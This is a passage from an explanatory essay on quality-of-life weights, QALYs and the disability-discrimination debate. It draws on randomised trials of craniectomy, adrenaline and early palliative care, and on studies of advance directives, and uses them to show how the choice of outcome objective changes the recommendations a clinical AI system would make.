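Most people also say they would risk a shorter life to avoid poor health when asked directly in a survey. In *Measuring patients' medical treatment preferences in advance care planning*, 76.6% of respondents preferred care that was more likely to shorten their lives but would not cause major health problems. The other 23.4% wanted to live as long as possible, even with a higher risk of such problems.

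### Turning judgements into numbers

Rubin's scale shows whether someone ranks a state above or below death, but not by how much. Albert Wu, a health-outcomes researcher at Johns Hopkins, criticised the scale as too simple in *Health states worse than death* (2016) and thought its percentages were misleadingly high. He preferred methods in which people say what they would give up to escape a state.

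In a time trade-off, an interviewer might offer a choice between 20 years of blindness in one eye and 15 years of perfect health. If the person prefers the 20 years, the interviewer raises the number of healthy years until the two options seem equally good. Someone who finds them equally good at 17 healthy years values a year of blindness in one eye at 17/20, or 0.85, of a healthy year.

The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. A person can stay in the state for certain or take a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise kills at once. The value of the state is the $p$ at which the person has no preference. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a cure therefore values the state at 0.9. The gamble often produces higher values than the time trade-off, because many people dislike risking their lives even when the odds are good.

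A person who considers a state worse than death would give up all the time in it, so the ordinary trade-off cannot measure how bad it is. Interviewers can get round this by adding ten healthy years at the start. The person compares ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state with a shorter life of $x$ healthy years. If $v$ is the value of a year in the bad state, indifference between these lives means

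$$10 + 10v = x, \qquad v = \frac{x-10}{10}$$

Someone who would accept only four healthy years to avoid the bad decade values the state at −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1, from a person who would give up all ten healthy years.

Interviewing every patient this way would take too long, so health services usually give patients a short questionnaire and convert the answers using a table of values drawn from the public. One of the most widely used questionnaires is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* explains that on the resulting scale, full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative values.

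With five possible answers to each question, the current version describes 3,125 states. In *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues had members of the public value 102 of them and estimated the rest with a statistical model. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, the sample contained 1,200 adults, and the worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, had a value of −0.567. That corresponds to giving up almost six of ten healthy years to avoid ten years in that state.

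The questionnaire has no item for memory, recognition or consciousness. A permanently unconscious patient has extreme problems with moving, washing and usual activities, but an observer might reasonably record no pain and no anxiety. The patient would then score better than an awake person with extreme problems in all five areas. For the woman who injured her brain on the stairs, the questionnaire omits the losses her doctors and son talk about most.

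The values also depend on the circumstances people imagine. In *Does context matter?*, British respondents valued 12.2% of EQ-5D states as worse than death when given no further information, and 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live with limited support. The share rose from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, found that some of their 28 interviewees in Ghana preferred death partly to spare themselves and their families the expense, so their answers depended on the price of care as well as on the state of health.

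### The arithmetic of a QALY

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight of this kind. If a patient spends $t_i$ years in a state with weight $q_i$, the total is

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i q_i t_i$$

Suppose one treatment would give a patient two years in a state of health valued at 0.9, and another would give five years in a state valued at 0.3. The first yields $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ QALYs and the second $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. A system built to maximise QALYs would choose the first treatment, while one built to maximise survival would choose the second. A system rewarded for survival at 28 days would receive the same reward for either.

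Negative weights widen the difference between QALYs and survival. Five years in the worst EQ-5D state would be a success by any measure of survival, but would count as about −2.8 QALYs, which is lower than the zero for immediate death.

A small change in the weights can reverse the choice between the two treatments. If the health state in the longer life were worth 0.36 instead of 0.3, the totals would be equal. Researchers' values for people in poor health differ by more than that. *EQ-5D population norms for England* applied two tables of values to the same questionnaire answers. The averages for the whole population were almost identical, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who described their own health as very bad, they were 0.243 and 0.313. The values therefore differ most for the patients for whom a survival goal most needs correcting.

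### How people rate their own lives with a disability

William Peace, a writer paralysed since he was 18, had lived with six of the ten states in the Philadelphia survey. In *States Worse than Death*, Peace (2016) described incontinence as a problem to manage and took people's dread of nursing homes as a criticism of the homes. In hospital, he most feared that a compassionate doctor would decide he had suffered enough. Peace reported the combined figures as if every patient had answered "worse", and said that none of them had experienced the states. Rubin says only that most were not in them at the time. But Peace's main objection still stands. The researchers learned how people imagined lives like his, whereas he considered his own life good.

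In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that more than half of the people they interviewed with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tended to assume the opposite. They called this contrast the disability paradox. Catherine Auriemma said in *Quality of life important to ICU patients but clinicians lack data* that many people would tolerate disability far better than they expect, and that hospitals should track how intensive care survivors fare so that families can have better information.

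People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate through eye movements. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their quality of life, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier.

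The researchers had sent the survey to 168 people, not all of whom replied, so the answers may overrepresent those who were coping well. Only 7% of respondents wanted euthanasia, but 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. People can evidently be happy with their present lives and still not want every treatment that might extend them.

Experience of illness does not raise the value people give to every state of health. Permanent coma was rated as worse than death by 28% of nursing-home residents and 66% of younger healthy adults. But the figures for severe stroke were similar, at 29% of stroke survivors and 30% of the younger healthy adults. The survivors may have had milder strokes than the one they rated, but their answers are still a reason not to add a fixed amount to every public estimate.

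Adaptation is hardest to judge after a severe brain injury, when many patients cannot report how they feel. In 82% of 184 such cases, relatives thought the patient would want at least to be able to think and communicate. Of 81 patients whose relatives set that minimum and who left hospital alive, 26 had reached it about six months later, 46 were alive but had not, and nine had died. In interviews with 17 families of survivors, some were getting used to the new situation and others were considering whether to let the patient die. If a system learned how to weight states of health only from survivors who could answer questions, it would miss most of the people in the first group of difficult cases, those who lived but could not communicate.

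Economists who defend public values reply that people may adapt partly by lowering their hopes, and that someone may describe life as good while still wanting very much to walk again. Taxpayers can also reasonably expect a say in how a public service spends their money. These are reasonable arguments for using public values in a national budget, but much weaker ones for overriding a patient's own view of her life.

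### The discrimination objection

The main moral objection to QALYs is that they give less value to saving the life of a disabled person, and more accurate weights would not remove it. Suppose two people need the same life-saving operation, and each would live another ten years after it. The first would be in full health, so those years count as 10 QALYs. The second has a long-standing disability, weighted at 0.6, that the operation would not change, so the same ten years count as 6 QALYs. A health service willing to pay £30,000 per QALY could spend up to £300,000 to save the first person but only £180,000 to save the second.

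Both would lose ten years by dying, and the disabled person may want those years just as much. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone who already has the bad luck of a disability then gets a lower priority for rescue because of it. If people without the disability have set the weight too low, the disadvantage grows. But Harris's objection would apply even if 0.6 were a perfect measure of the person's well-being.

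Defenders reply that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, and that health agencies mostly compare treatments, not individual patients. They also point out that weights below 1 let treatments for disability count as valuable. Raising someone's health from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years gains 3 QALYs. If the disability had a weight of 1, even a complete cure would gain nothing. Economists call this the QALY trap. A health service therefore needs weights to value an improvement, but it doesn't follow that the same weights should determine how much a life is worth saving.

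One solution is to value added years of life differently from improvements in quality of life. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit organisation that assesses drug prices, reports the equal value of life-years gained alongside QALYs. This measure gives every added year the same weight, 0.851, roughly the average for the US population. Both people in the example would then gain 8.51 units from the operation. Improvements during years a patient would have lived anyway still receive ordinary quality weights.

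The equal-value measure solves the problem of the operation but ignores quality during the added years. If treatment added all the years in the earlier choice between treatments, two years at 0.9 would count as 1.7 units and five years at 0.3 as 4.3. The longer life would again score higher, even if the patient were permanently unconscious. An AI designer who adopted this measure to protect disabled patients could therefore bring back much of the error in a simple survival goal.

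### Legal limits in America and current practice in England

The discrimination objection has influenced American law for decades. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first plan for rationing Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, partly because its rankings drew on public views about life with disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred a federally created research institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending care. It also barred the health department from using QALYs, or similar measures that discount life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment in Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65. The Act does not stop private insurers or independent researchers from calculating QALYs.

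A 2024 rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act applies to organisations that receive money from the health department, including nearly all American hospitals. It prohibits them from denying someone a service, or offering it on unequal terms, by using a measure or tool that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. The rule doesn't mention QALYs, and it doesn't prohibit other uses of such measures, such as academic research. It took effect in July 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued that September, but the provision was still in force at the end of 2025.

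England uses QALYs openly. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares the extra cost of a treatment with the QALYs it adds when recommending what the National Health Service should fund. *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025) set out a new standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The higher threshold was in use by November 2026. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports that estimate from the drug industry's trade body.

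NICE is also changing the weights, which its *Better data for better decisions* describes as reflecting what society considers important about quality of life. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new British values for the five-level EQ-5D. The worst state has almost the same value as before, but OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* predicts that the change will favour treatments that extend life over those that improve its quality. A year in moderately poor health now tends to score higher, which raises the value of adding such a year and lowers the value of relieving the poor health. A medicine can therefore be judged better or worse value for money even if its effects on patients have not changed.

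### What an AI designer can use

NICE applies average weights when it evaluates a treatment for a whole group of patients. A clinical AI system with QALYs as its objective would apply them to one patient at a time, sometimes while doctors were deciding whether to continue life support. The public's average values are a much weaker justification for using the weights this way.

The weights do correct a real omission. With them, the brain-injury system's final reward would be higher for a patient who walked out of hospital than for one still on a ventilator, which would push the software towards the treatment more likely to produce that recovery.

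But average weights can also make a disagreement about values look like a medical fact. They would undervalue continued life for Peace, and for Wanglie as her husband described her wishes. They might overvalue it for someone with moderate disabilities who wants no more intensive care. Because training adds up rewards across patients, lives with lower weights have less influence on the policy. If the software cannot tell two groups apart and must choose one treatment for both, it may choose the treatment that helps the group with higher weights, even when the other group would lose just as many years.

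Individual weights could reduce these errors. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* describes a survey that establishes how a person values the EQ-5D areas and what state, if any, they consider equivalent to death. In an earlier British study, a survey using the same approach took participants about nine minutes on average and found large differences even among people of similar age or religious commitment. However, few patients would have completed such a survey before an emergency, and those who had might since have changed their minds.

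Designers can still use average weights to check a system trained on survival. They could count how often its recommendations would keep patients alive in states that most people consider about as bad as death, or worse, and repeat the count with several sets of weights. If the count is high, the hospital would know which patients' wishes it needs to ask about before following the software, but it would not be justified in withdrawing treatment from any of them on that basis.

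## Randomised trials in which survival and recovery came apart

Quality weights change a treatment decision only if enough of the people the treatment saves end up in states that others dread. Hospital records are a poor guide to how many do, because doctors choose whom to treat and may choose the patients they expect to do well. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so any large difference between the groups is much more likely to be due to the treatment.

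Decompressive craniectomy, an operation for severe brain injury, has been a test case. An injured brain may swell, and because the skull cannot expand, the pressure inside it rises and can cut off the brain's blood supply. If other treatments fail to lower the pressure, surgeons can remove a large section of the skull and rebuild the skull weeks or months later. The operation makes room for the swelling but does not repair damage already done. Doctors had long worried that it simply left more people alive in a vegetative state.

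### RESCUEicp

Between 2004 and 2014, doctors at 52 hospitals in 20 countries tested the operation as a last resort in a trial called RESCUEicp. They enrolled 408 patients aged 10 to 65 whose skull pressure had stayed high for at least an hour despite two stages of treatment. The woman who fell down the stairs would have been too old to take part. The doctors also excluded anyone whose injury they judged unsurvivable. They assigned half the patients to the operation and the rest to continued medical care, which usually meant adding barbiturates, drugs that put the patient into a deep coma to lower the pressure.

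Six months later, assessors who did not know the group assignments rated 389 of the patients on the Extended Glasgow Outcome Scale (GOSE), which has eight steps from death (1) to upper good recovery (8). The table combines the two steps for moderate disability into one category and the two for good recovery into another.

| Outcome at six months | Surgery (201 patients) | Medical care (188 patients) |
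|---|---|---|
| Death | 26.9% | 48.9% |
| Vegetative state | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Lower severe disability (depends on others for care) | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Upper severe disability (independent at home, needs help to shop or travel) | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Moderate disability (independent outside the home too) | 23.4% | 19.7% |
| Good recovery (able to resume normal activities) | 4.0% | 6.9% |

For every 100 patients assigned to surgery instead of medical care, about 22 more survived. Of those 22, six were in a vegetative state, eight had lower severe disability, and eight were at least independent at home. The old worry was therefore partly justified, because surgery left more people in a vegetative state, but they were only about a quarter of the additional survivors.

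### The same results under different objectives

If an AI system had to choose between the two treatments from these results alone, its choice would depend on what its designers had told it to maximise.

| Objective at six months | Surgery | Medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| At least independent at home | 42.8% | 34.6% |
| Moderate disability or better | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| Good recovery | 4.0% | 6.9% |

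A system rewarded for survival would choose surgery by a wide margin. If it used the same scores as the brain-injury system described earlier, plus 50 for a living patient and minus 50 for a dead one, but applied them at six months, surgery would average 23.1 points and medical care 1.1. The treatments are almost level if the objective is moderate disability or better. More patients made a good recovery with medical care than with surgery, 13 against 8, but the difference may be due to chance. Even surgery's lead on independence at home is uncertain, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight if the treatments were equally good.

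Each of these objectives draws a single line and treats everyone on the same side of it alike. Quality weights avoid that. For illustration, let death count as 0, a vegetative state as −0.4, lower severe disability as 0, upper severe disability as 0.3, moderate disability as 0.7 and good recovery as 1. These weights are invented to show the arithmetic and do not come from a survey. Multiplying each outcome's share of patients by its weight gives surgery a score of

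$$0.085(-0.4) + 0.219(0) + 0.154(0.3) + 0.234(0.7) + 0.040(1) \approx 0.216$$

The same sum for medical care is about 0.222, slightly higher than for surgery. If lower severe disability counts as 0.1 instead of 0, surgery scores 0.238 and medical care 0.237. Surgery scores higher once that weight passes roughly 0.09.

Neither lead means much statistically, because with groups of this size the margin of error on the difference between the scores is about ±0.07, more than ten times the difference. Software built to choose the higher score would still choose one, and its recommendation could look as firm as the one based on survival, for which the evidence is far stronger.

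The scores also leave out outcomes that patients might care about. Patients in the surgical group who survived intensive care typically left it after 15 days, compared with about 21 days in the medical group. Doctors reported complications in 16.3% of the surgical group and 9.2% of the medical group.

### How the results changed over two years

By 12 months, 30.4% of the surgical group and 52.0% of the medical group had died. Surgery still produced 22 additional survivors for every 100 patients assigned to it, and their condition was better than at six months. Thirteen were now at least independent at home, four had lower severe disability and five were in a vegetative state. With the original illustrative weights, surgery now scores 0.269 and medical care 0.230. Measuring outcomes at 12 months instead of six therefore reverses the order, as changing a weight does, although the difference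 is still within the margin of error.

*Evaluation of Outcomes Among Patients With Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension* (2022) reports that 33.5% of surgical patients and 54.0% of those given medical care had died by the two-year follow-up. Of the 21 additional survivors per 100 patients treated surgically, four were in a vegetative state, two had lower severe disability, seven had upper severe disability and eight had moderate disability. Good recovery was equally common in both groups, at about 11%.

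Meglio (2022) reports in *Decompressive Craniectomy Shows Greater Improvements in Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension Than Standard Treatment* that 30.4% of the surgical group moved up at least one step on the scale between six months and two years, compared with 14.5% of the medical group. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the percentages include patients who had died by six months and so could not improve, and the medical group had more of them. Most patients in both groups stayed on the same step, so families could not count on improvement.

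A reward calculated at 28 days would capture most of surgery's effect on survival but none of the later recovery that makes the operation easier to defend.

The trial compared operating straight away with trying drugs first, with the option of operating later if the patient got worse. Doctors ended up operating on 37.2% of the medical group. If these late operations saved lives, the trial understates how much surgery improves survival. They may also have left some patients in the medical group alive with severe disabilities. Software trained on these records would need to distinguish the treatment each patient was assigned from the one they received. Regrouping patients by the treatment they received would bring back the bias that randomisation removed, because doctors operated late on those who were deteriorating.

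### What counts as a favourable outcome

In brain-injury trials, a favourable outcome had for decades meant independence both at home and outside it, which is step 5 or higher on the GOSE. The RESCUEicp investigators lowered the threshold to step 4, independence at home, before seeing the results, because they expected many poor outcomes among patients this badly injured. At 12 months, 45.4% of the surgical group and 32.4% of the medical group had a favourable outcome by this definition, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The figures were 32.0% and 28.5% by the usual definition.

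In *Patient Outcomes at Twelve Months after Early Decompressive Craniectomy* (2020), Cooper, Rosenfeld and colleagues, who ran a rival trial, called the lower line valid but thought it a matter of opinion whether such a life is a good target for treatment. A patient on step 4 can be alone at home for more than eight hours but cannot do the shopping. Honeybul, a neurosurgeon in Perth, objects that the operation reduced deaths in trials only by increasing the number of severely disabled and dependent survivors. His objection fits the six-month results well but the two-year results less well, since eight of the 21 additional survivors at two years had moderate disability.

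In a 2017 editorial, the anaesthetist Per-Arne Lönnqvist went further and concluded that surgeons should not use the operation in this setting. He wanted doctors to judge such treatments by survival without disability, and by that standard he found no true long-term benefit. The RESCUEicp investigators Menon, Kolias and colleagues replied in *Survival with disability. Whose life is it, anyway?* that his standard implies that life with any lasting disability is not worth living. They pointed out that people with moderate disability are usually in paid or voluntary work, though not in their old jobs, and that some patients adapt to disabilities they once thought unacceptable. They also asked whether he would offer only palliative care to someone with diabetes or kidney failure whose new illness might leave them more disabled.

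Their reply is a persuasive argument against a rule that nobody should have the operation, but a weaker one for drawing the line at step 4. Wherever the line is drawn, a count of favourable outcomes treats a vegetative state and death as equally bad, so the additional vegetative survivors do not count against surgery. A patient who dreads that state more than death would want them to. Menon and colleagues accept that clinicians should not set the threshold alone, writing that "the person who needs to accept an outcome is the patient."

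### Letting the patient's values decide

Lazaridis (2020), in *Deciding Under Uncertainty*, sets out how a family and a doctor could do this with the RESCUEicp results. The method is expected utility, a standard tool of decision theory. For each treatment $i$, one takes the probability $P_i(O)$ of each outcome $O$, multiplies it by the value $U(O)$ that the patient places on that outcome, and adds up the results:

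$$EU(i) = \sum_{O} P_i(O)\,U(O)$$

The illustrative scores above use the same formula, but here the values come from the patient, usually through relatives, because the patient is unconscious. Lazaridis does not think families need to give exact numbers, and works mainly with rankings.

Surgery is the better choice for a patient who wants above all to stay alive, or who would accept being independent only at home. For a patient who cares most about full independence, the two treatments are about equally good, unless that patient would also rather die than live dependent on others. Barbiturates are then better, because they offer the same chance of full independence with a lower risk of surviving severely disabled.

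Lazaridis applies this to a 57-year-old man with a severe brain injury from a car crash. He lived alone, spent most of his time reading and enjoyed visits. He had often said that he would rather be dead than vegetative, but had not recorded this in an advance directive. His relatives disagreed about what to do until someone asked whether he could accept being left alone at home for some hours but needing help outside. They agreed that he could, and the analysis recommended surgery.

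That recommendation depends on a simplification. Surgery improved the chance of being at least independent at home, but it also raised the risk of the state the man feared most from 2.1% to 8.5%. Suppose that independence at home or better counts as 1, that death and lower severe disability count as 0, and that a vegetative state counts as $-v$. On the six-month figures, surgery is the better choice if

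$$0.428 - 0.085v > 0.346 - 0.021v, \qquad v < 1.3 \text{ (approximately)}$$

Surgery is therefore still right for him unless a vegetative state would be worse than death by at least 1.3 times as much as independence at home would be better than death. If he dreaded lower severe disability as much as a vegetative state, that threshold would fall to about 0.6. His relatives would therefore also have needed to judge how he would feel about lower severe disability, which is a harder question.

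The wording of the results could also have affected their answer. In the example, the doctors tell the family that of 22 additional survivors, six were vegetative and the other 16 depended on daily support. By the trial's estimate, though, eight of those 16 were at least independent at home. Lazaridis cautions that the probabilities are averages from one trial. Its patients were in their early to mid-thirties on average, and a man of 57 may have worse odds.

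As in the futility disputes, better data can make the probabilities more accurate but cannot determine how much a patient values each outcome. Opposite treatments can therefore be justified for two patients with identical scans and the same probabilities.

### DECRA: lower pressure without better recovery

An earlier trial, DECRA, tested the operation sooner in treatment and at lower pressures. Its 155 patients were adults under 60 who had damage spread through the brain and had reached hospital within the previous three days. Surgery lowered the pressure and shortened the time on a ventilator, but death rates were similar, at 19% with surgery and 18% without. After six months, 70% of the surgical patients had an unfavourable outcome by the usual definition, compared with 51% of the others.

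The strength of the evidence for that difference depends on the statistical correction. More of the surgical patients had arrived with pupils that did not react to light, a sign of severe injury. *The Current Status of Decompressive Craniectomy in Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for this imbalance. Cooper and colleagues later corrected for overall severity, using the pupils' reactions at enrolment, and the difference remained significant. By 12 months it had narrowed to 59% against 48%, a gap that may be due to chance. Eight of the 73 surgical patients were then in a vegetative state, compared with two of the 82 others, and six had made a good recovery, compared with 17.

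In DECRA, a reward for survival would have scored the two treatments almost equally. A reward for lower pressure inside the skull or fewer days on a ventilator would have scored the operation higher, although the patients who had it recovered no better and perhaps worse. Doctors treat the pressure because high pressure damages the brain, but removing part of the skull to lower it has harms of its own, including surgical complications.

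Hawryluk, Rubiano and colleagues (2020), in the American *Guidelines for the Management of Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, recommend the operation for pressure that stays high late in treatment, as in RESCUEicp, and advise against it for the early rises studied in DECRA. They say neither trial is definitive. They report, from anecdotal evidence, that the trials had not changed practice much, probably because doctors find it hard to withhold an operation that might save a life, even when they think recovery is unlikely.

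### Adrenaline after cardiac arrest

In the PARAMEDIC2 trial, adrenaline looked less impressive the closer the measure came to what patients want. Between 2014 and 2017, British ambulance crews treated 8,014 adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not restarted after initial resuscitation. The trial randomly assigned each patient to receive either adrenaline, which paramedics had used for decades, or a saline placebo. Neither the crews nor the patients knew which treatment was given.

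| | Adrenaline | Salt water |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat returned before hospital | 36.3% | 11.7% |
| Alive after 30 days | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Left hospital without severe neurological impairment | 2.2% | 1.9% |

*A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* found that adrenaline tripled the chance of restarting the heart and raised survival by about a third, or one more survivor for every 112 patients treated. The difference in survival without severe impairment was small enough that it could have been due to chance, because more of the survivors given adrenaline left hospital severely impaired (39 of 126, compared with 16 of 90 in the other group). Even the least impaired of them could not walk or attend to their bodily needs without help.

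The higher rate of severe impairment among survivors given adrenaline, 31.0% against 17.8%, does not prove that the drug damages the brains of people who would have recovered without it. It may do so in some cases, since it can reduce blood flow in the brain's smallest vessels. But the difference could also arise if adrenaline mostly saved people whose brains had already gone too long without oxygen. The trial groups were almost the same size, so the raw numbers are comparable. In the adrenaline group, 36 more people left hospital alive with a known outcome, of whom 23 were severely impaired and 13 were not.

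Before the trial, the researchers asked patients and the public what mattered to them. According to The Hospitalist, lead investigator Gavin Perkins said that survival without brain damage mattered more to respondents than survival alone. The trial's main outcome was nevertheless survival at 30 days, which adrenaline improved.

Achana, Petrou and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effectiveness of adrenaline for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, converted the results into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). At discharge, survivors' average quality weight was 0.48 in the adrenaline group and 0.60 in the other group. Over the survivors' lifetimes, adrenaline cost about £81,000 per QALY gained, well above what the National Health Service normally pays. The estimate fell to about £16,000 when the researchers included the benefit to people who received donated organs, because 40 patients in the adrenaline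 group became donors, compared with 24 in the other group. Whether to count that benefit is an ethical question. A health service may reasonably do so, but a system advising on one patient's treatment would then be letting her possible value to strangers influence her care.

### When comfort did not cost survival

Trials of early palliative care suggest that a designer who gives more weight to quality of life need not accept more deaths, although the trials of surgery and adrenaline might suggest otherwise. Palliative care treats pain, breathlessness and distress, and helps patients decide what they want from the rest of their treatment. In these trials doctors added it to ordinary cancer care, though many people associate it with giving up.

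In 2010 Jennifer Temel and colleagues published a trial in patients with lung cancer that had spread. One group saw a palliative care team every month, starting soon after diagnosis, while the other saw one only if the patient, family or cancer doctor asked. *Early Palliative Care in Advanced Hematologic Malignancies* reports that patients who had the early visits had better quality of life, fewer symptoms of depression and less aggressive treatment near death. They also lived longer, and *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* reports a difference in median survival of 2.7 months.

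A later trial, ENABLE III, gave two groups of patients with advanced cancer the same palliative support, but one group started about three months later. After a year, 63% of those who started early were alive, compared with 48% of those who waited. In a trial of 136 patients with advanced cancer, Grudzen and colleagues began palliative care in the emergency department for one group and gave the other usual care. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care* reports that quality of life improved more in the palliative care group over 12 weeks. Median survival was 289 days in that group and 132 days with usual care, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

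The evidence suggests that adding palliative care early can make patients more comfortable without shortening their lives, but it is too weak to conclude that palliative care generally prolongs life. *Timing Matters*, a systematic review, covers 41 randomised trials in advanced cancer, and 32 of them found a significant clinical benefit, most consistently in quality of life and symptoms. The trials varied widely in when palliative care began and how often patients received it.

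That bears on which choices designers give their software, though it does not settle what to do for an unconscious patient on a ventilator who would probably die if it were withdrawn. Even a reward based only on survival would have favoured recommending early palliative care to Temel's patients, if the system had that option. The treatment systems described earlier choose among such things as drug doses, feeding and blood-pressure ranges, without the option of a visit from a palliative care team.

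## Studies of how well a patient's wishes are recorded, guessed and predicted

The man injured in the car crash had left no written instructions, so his relatives had to work out what he would have wanted. Many families have to do the same. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to limit treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. For the rest, doctors depend on what the patient recorded earlier or on what someone else thinks the patient would choose.

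### Documents and medical orders

An advance directive is a document that states a person's treatment wishes, or names someone to make decisions for her, in case she becomes unable to decide. A living will states wishes, for example that she wants no ventilator if she is permanently unconscious. A health-care proxy form names a surrogate, the person who will decide for her. If she has named nobody, most American states give the role to relatives from a standard list.

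Doctors write orders, which staff can follow at once. A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order tells staff not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart or breathing stops. It covers nothing else, so a patient with a DNR order may still want antibiotics, dialysis or surgery. A POLST form, originally short for Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment, records the wishes of a seriously ill or frail person as signed orders on CPR and other treatments. The form goes with the patient between home, ambulance, nursing home and hospital.

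Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act in 1990, the year the Supreme Court ruled in Nancy Cruzan's case. The Act made hospitals tell patients about advance directives on admission and note in the medical record whether each patient had one, though writing one was optional.

### SUPPORT and the limits of paperwork

The SUPPORT study tested whether better information and more conversation would change how people died in hospital. It enrolled 9,105 seriously ill adults in five American teaching hospitals, and 47% of them died within six months. Connors, Dawson and colleagues first observed 4,301 of the patients for two years without trying to change their care, as they reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995). Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid CPR, and doctors wrote 46% of DNR orders within two days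 of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Relatives reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

Over the next two years, the researchers ran a trial with the doctors of another 4,804 patients. They grouped the doctors by specialty and randomly assigned each group to ordinary practice or to extra help. Doctors who got extra help received estimates of each patient's chance of being alive on each day up to six months, along with forecasts of disability and the outcome of CPR. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with patients, families and doctors to find out what patients wanted, explain the likely outcomes and encourage planning.

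None of the five planned outcomes improved. Doctors in the intervention group wrote DNR orders no earlier and no more often, and hospitals used no fewer resources. Patients spent about as long in intensive care, on a ventilator or comatose before they died, and their pain was if anything slightly worse. Doctors may have been a little more likely to know who did not want CPR, but that difference could have been due to chance. Only slightly more patients discussed CPR, 40% in the intervention group compared with 37% of the others. The survival estimates were an early version of the forecasts that clinical AI now produces, and doctors who received them treated patients much as before.

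Better record-keeping didn't help much either. In *Advance directives for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Teno, Lynn and colleagues (1997) compared the care of SUPPORT patients before and after the 1990 Act took effect. About 21% had an advance directive beforehand, and the share barely changed. The share of directives mentioned in medical records rose from 6% before the Act to 35% after it, and to 78% when SUPPORT's nurses were also at work. But after the Act, among patients who wanted to forgo resuscitation, 58% of those with a directive had a DNR order, compared with 54% of those without one. Staff attempted resuscitation at death on 9% of patients with a directive and 17% of those without. That difference was not statistically significant, though some benefit remains possible. Only 12% of patients with a directive had talked to a doctor while completing it, and by the second week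 only one doctor in four knew that it existed.

*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers many explanations for the intervention's failure. Doctors may have found it too easy to ignore the nurses, the programme may have been too polite or started too late, or the researchers may have been wrong to think that improving individual decisions would improve care.

In 2004 Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in "Enough: The Failure of the Living Will" that better forms would not fix living wills, because failures were too common at every stage. For a living will to work, people have to write one, know what they would want in a future illness and express it clearly. The document then has to reach whoever is making the decision, and that person has to understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider recommended that most people name a proxy, and thought living wills were useful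 mainly when the crisis is close and the patient's wishes are specific and strong.

Living wills are also hard to word. Even if the woman who fell down the stairs had put what she told her son into a living will, her doctors would still have to decide whether it applied when she had a small chance of speaking again.

### The dispute over planning

Advance care planning is a broader process in which people discuss their values, choose a surrogate and usually write down their wishes. *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care in elderly patients* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of it in 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over in Melbourne. Trained staff helped half of them to plan, and the other half received usual care. Among the patients who died within six months, staff knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 in the planning group and 8 of the 27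 in the usual-care group. Bereaved relatives in the planning group had less stress, anxiety and depression. Global Family Doctor's *Advanced care planning benefits patients and families* reports that patients and families were also more satisfied.

Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted a case as a success only if staff knew the patient's wishes. The usual-care group would therefore have scored badly even if every patient had happened to get the right treatment. The finding that relatives were less distressed does not depend on this measure.

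*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) cited five larger trials, with about 15,000 participants in total, most of them nursing-home residents. None found a meaningful difference in the use of health care, quality of life or how well treatment matched patients' goals. The paper listed eight steps that must all succeed for planning to work, from the patient accurately imagining a future illness to the health system paying for the care she wants. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would succeed only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time.

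They also thought that directives could do harm, as when some overwhelmed hospitals followed written documents during the COVID-19 pandemic instead of talking to patients or surrogates. They would still have patients appoint a trusted surrogate, but would put the rest of the effort into better conversations when a real decision arises.

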